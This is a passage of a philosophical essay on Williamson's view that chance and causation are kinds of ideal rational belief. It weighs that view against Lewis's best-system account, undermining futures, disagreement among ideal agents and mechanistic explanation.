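It is also unclear what belief adds to the definition of chance. If ideal inference from history yields exactly 0.48, calibration makes the ideal agent believe to degree 0.48 that the atom will decay, and the definition gives 0.48 as the chance, which the inference had already supplied. Suppose instead that for a unique event, such as the result of an election, ideal inference yields only the range from 0.6 to 0.7. Objective Bayesians would have the agent equivocate and believe to degree 0.6, so 0.6 would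 be the chance. It is hard to accept that a norm of caution could determine a fact about the election. If the agent may instead choose any degree of belief within the range, the event has no definite chance. This seems more sensible, but it leaves no role for the equivocation norm.

### Lewis's best system

Lewis considered a view much like Williamson's in 1980. He derived from the Principal Principle that the chance of A at a time is

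C(A | H and T),

where C is any reasonable prior, H is the complete history up to that time, and T is the complete theory of how chances depend on history. If T is the same in every possible world, we can leave it out, and chance becomes reasonable belief given history alone.

Lewis hesitated because this implies that any two perfectly reasonable people who knew the whole of history would have exactly the same degrees of belief, and he found it hard to believe that reason leaves "so little leeway". He looked for norms strict enough to secure this agreement. Reasonable priors should obey the probability axioms, avoid dogmatism and favour worlds in which the future resembles the past, but one can distort a prior slightly without breaking any of these rules. Principles of indifference might narrow the choice further, but nobody can obey too many of them at once, and it is hard to justify preferring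 some to others.

Objective Bayesians already think that reason leaves very little leeway in what to believe, so they can accept the implication more easily than Lewis could. But they have to hope that complete evidence makes the choice of language irrelevant, because otherwise the chance of an event could depend on the ideal agent's language.

In 1994 Lewis adopted a different account, on which the laws of nature belong to the system that best summarises the whole history of the universe, and the chances are the probabilities that these laws imply. The best system is the one with the best combination of simplicity, strength and fit with what happens. For example, a law that gives cobalt-60 a half-life of 5.27 years is simple and informative, and it fits the observed decays. It is far simpler than a list of every decay that ever occurs, though less informative, and it is more informative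 than the simple statement "Some atoms decay".

Lewis rejected the idea that chance is the degree of belief warranted by our total available evidence. Even if all our evidence came from misleading samples, he argued, the chances would be the same. Williamson replies that the entire history of the universe contains many large samples and much other relevant information.

This answers the objection as Lewis put it, but the history so far could also be misleading. Suppose physicists have made only three atoms of a new element, each with a chance of 1/2 of decaying within a minute. There is a 1/8 chance that all three do, in which case Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 that a fourth atom will too. Williamson could say that an ideal agent would also use what is known about similar nuclei.

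Early in the universe, though, there was less of this other information. The chance that a cobalt-60 atom decays within one year is about 0.12. Before any atom had decayed, the record of events offered little support for 0.12 over 0.5. If chance were belief based on that record alone, the chance of decay might have started near 0.5 and moved towards 0.12 as decays accumulated. But physicists think it was 0.12 all along. The ideal agent can get this right only if she also knows how chances depend on history. The natural source of that knowledge is the rest of history, including the future, and this is the source Lewis used.

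### Futures that undermine present chances

Making chances depend on the future leads to a paradox. Imagine a world of only ten coin tosses, five of which land heads. Suppose the best system for this world gives heads a chance of 1/2 on each toss, while the best system for a world with ten heads would give heads a chance of 1.

1. Before the first toss, the chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows the true theory of chance should believe to this degree that all ten tosses will land heads.
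2. But if they all landed heads, that theory would be false. Since she knows that it is true, she should be certain that they will not.

Her degree of belief can't be both 1/1,024 and 0. Philosophers call a future like the one with ten heads an undermining future, because it has some chance of happening, but if it did happen, the present chances would have been different. Such futures can be likely. The chance of exactly five heads in ten tosses is about 0.25, so if the chance of heads had to equal the overall frequency, an undermining future would have a chance of about 0.75.

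Lewis used this kind of argument in 1980 to reject the idea that the global pattern of events determines the chances. When he accepted that idea in 1994, he changed the Principal Principle instead. Under the new version, someone who knows the theory of chance should match her belief in A to the chance of A given that the theory is true. The chance of ten heads given the theory is 0, so the contradiction disappears. Williamson thinks the intuitive paradox remains, since there is still a chance of a future in which the present chances would have been different.

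Finn (2014) argues in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* that the repair fails because Lewis misdiagnosed the problem. Humean supervenience is Lewis's thesis that worlds like ours can't differ in any way, including their chances, without differing in the arrangement of local properties in space and time. Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, against a wide consensus, that the original Principal Principle might not contradict this thesis.

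In 2005 Williamson considered undermining a problem for Lewis's account of chance but not for his own, because ultimate belief depends only on the past and present. He later conceded that the ideal way of inferring chances from history may depend on all of history. The example of the early universe suggests that it does. He therefore left open whether chance is a kind of rational belief.

In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn develops an alternative to both this definition and the best-system account. Starting from a critique of Lewis, he treats objective chance as something we project onto the world. He presents this view as a reinterpretation of de Finetti's position.

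Williamson still defends the definition of causation because he thinks undermining does not affect it. A chance belongs to a particular time and assigns probabilities to possible futures, including some in which that chance would have been different. The claim that smoking causes cancer is not tied to a particular time and does not assign probabilities to possible futures. If the future had gone differently, other causal claims might have been true, but that possibility does not contradict the causal claims that are true.

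Williamson seems to be right that there is no contradiction, but the definition has an odd consequence. Suppose Ann took an aspirin this morning and her headache went away. Whether the aspirin relieved it could depend on how people respond to aspirin centuries from now. Most of us think that, if the aspirin worked, this was already settled when her headache went away. Williamson could reply that past trials and the chemistry of aspirin are normally enough to settle the question, so later evidence would rarely change the answer.

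### Whether the costs of error matter

If the consequences of error affect even ideal inference, two agents with the same complete evidence might disagree about the facts. A regulator who fears approving a useless drug might not accept that the drug works, while a patient who fears missing a cure might accept it.

Williamson first replies that such differences may disappear as evidence increases. This is plausible for cobalt-60. A single gram contains about 10²² atoms, and if we observed them all for five years, the endpoints of the 95% and 99.9% confidence intervals for the chance of decay would differ by less than a hundred-billionth.

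Agreement is less plausible for unique events. Shan and colleagues discuss whether the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War. Political scientists can trace the steps from the assassination to the war, but this doesn't establish causation, because the war might have happened anyway. Even the total evidence contains only one instance of these events, so agents with different standards of proof might never agree.

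Williamson also suggests that the problem may not arise if only truths can be evidence, because ideal evidence could then never exclude the true chance. But this reply assumes that there is a true chance for the inference to get right or wrong, whereas on his definition ideal inference helps to determine what the true chance is.

If ideal agents still disagree, Williamson says we can either accept that chances and causes are partly relative to agents or count as facts only what all ideal agents would agree on. In *How Can Causal Explanations Explain?* (2013), he leaned towards the first option, allowing some subjectivity about what causes what when ideal causal epistemologies disagree. Shan and colleagues take the second. This preserves full objectivity, since no causal claim is true only relative to one person's standards, but it may leave many causal questions unanswered.

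How many depends on how far optimal causal epistemologies can differ. Shan and colleagues suggest six things that they should balance:

- reliability, so that causal claims lead to successful predictions, explanations and interventions;
- strength, so that science can establish and rule out enough claims to make progress;
- stability, so that later evidence is unlikely to overturn those claims;
- completeness, so that every causal claim receives a verdict or a degree of confidence;
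- simplicity;
- feasibility, so that people can use the theory in practice.

Some of these criteria conflict. If an epistemology lets us establish claims quickly, we will have to withdraw more of them later, and it isn't obvious that there is one right balance between strength and stability. Feasibility depends on who is inquiring, since a method that works for a large laboratory may be useless to someone with only a notebook.

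The demand for simplicity is particularly awkward for Williamson, because he had criticised Lewis's best system on the grounds that what is simple for a rocket scientist may be complicated for a robot. He had also claimed that ultimate belief suffers less from subjectivity. Lewis hoped that the world is such that one system comes out best on any reasonable standard, and Williamson now seems to need a similar hope about causal epistemologies.

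### What a causal explanation cites

When a doctor explains a patient's lung cancer by the patient's smoking, the doctor seems to cite something that produced the cancer. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, hold that such a claim instead indicates which inferences are appropriate, such as diagnoses and prognoses. But nobody's belief gave the patient cancer, and no actual person has the complete evidence on which the ideal belief rests, so it is hard to see how facts about this belief could explain the illness.

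Williamson answers that the mechanism explains her cancer. Chemicals in the smoke damaged the DNA in her lung cells, and some of the damaged cells multiplied. "Smoking caused her cancer" also explains it, more briefly, because it implies that some such facts exist, even if the doctor can't list them. Similarly, the structure of an unstable nucleus explains its decay, while the number 0.48 only summarises what we should expect. In his 2013 paper, Williamson argues that if mechanisms provide the explanations, rival theories of causality also struggle to account for causal explanations.

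The reply must include an account of what happens at the lowest level of a mechanism. "Damage" is itself a causal word, and if it too only expresses a belief, we need a further mechanism to explain the damage, and so on. Williamson recognises the risk of a regress and holds that the lowest-level mechanisms must work through something other than causal beliefs. He mentions basic activities, dispositional properties and fundamental laws as candidates.

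A critic can say that basic activities and dispositions are what they mean by causation in the world. Fundamental laws are a safer choice for Williamson, because a law need not mention causes. But Papineau builds causal relations out of laws, so he could use the same laws to explain both the cancer and the truth of the causal claim. The argument from parsimony then depends even more on whether Papineau's theory can handle the counterexamples.

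Absences are less of a problem here. When the two technicians failed to press the button and the reactor overheated, no process led from their failure to the overheating, but Williamson can explain the overheating by the fact that the cooling mechanism never started. He has criticised defenders of mechanistic theories for a similar move, because it gives them one account of causation for things that are present and another for absences. His own use of it avoids this problem because he is explaining the overheating, not defining what a cause is.

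His reply fits less well with another argument for the theory. Shan and colleagues report Samuel Taylor's argument that cognitive scientists need a theory of causality that does not prejudge whether all causal explanations of thought are mechanistic. They think epistemic causality is such a theory. But in his account of what causal explanations cite, Williamson assumes that mechanisms do the explaining. If some causal explanations of thought turn out not to be mechanistic, he will need a different account of why they explain anything.
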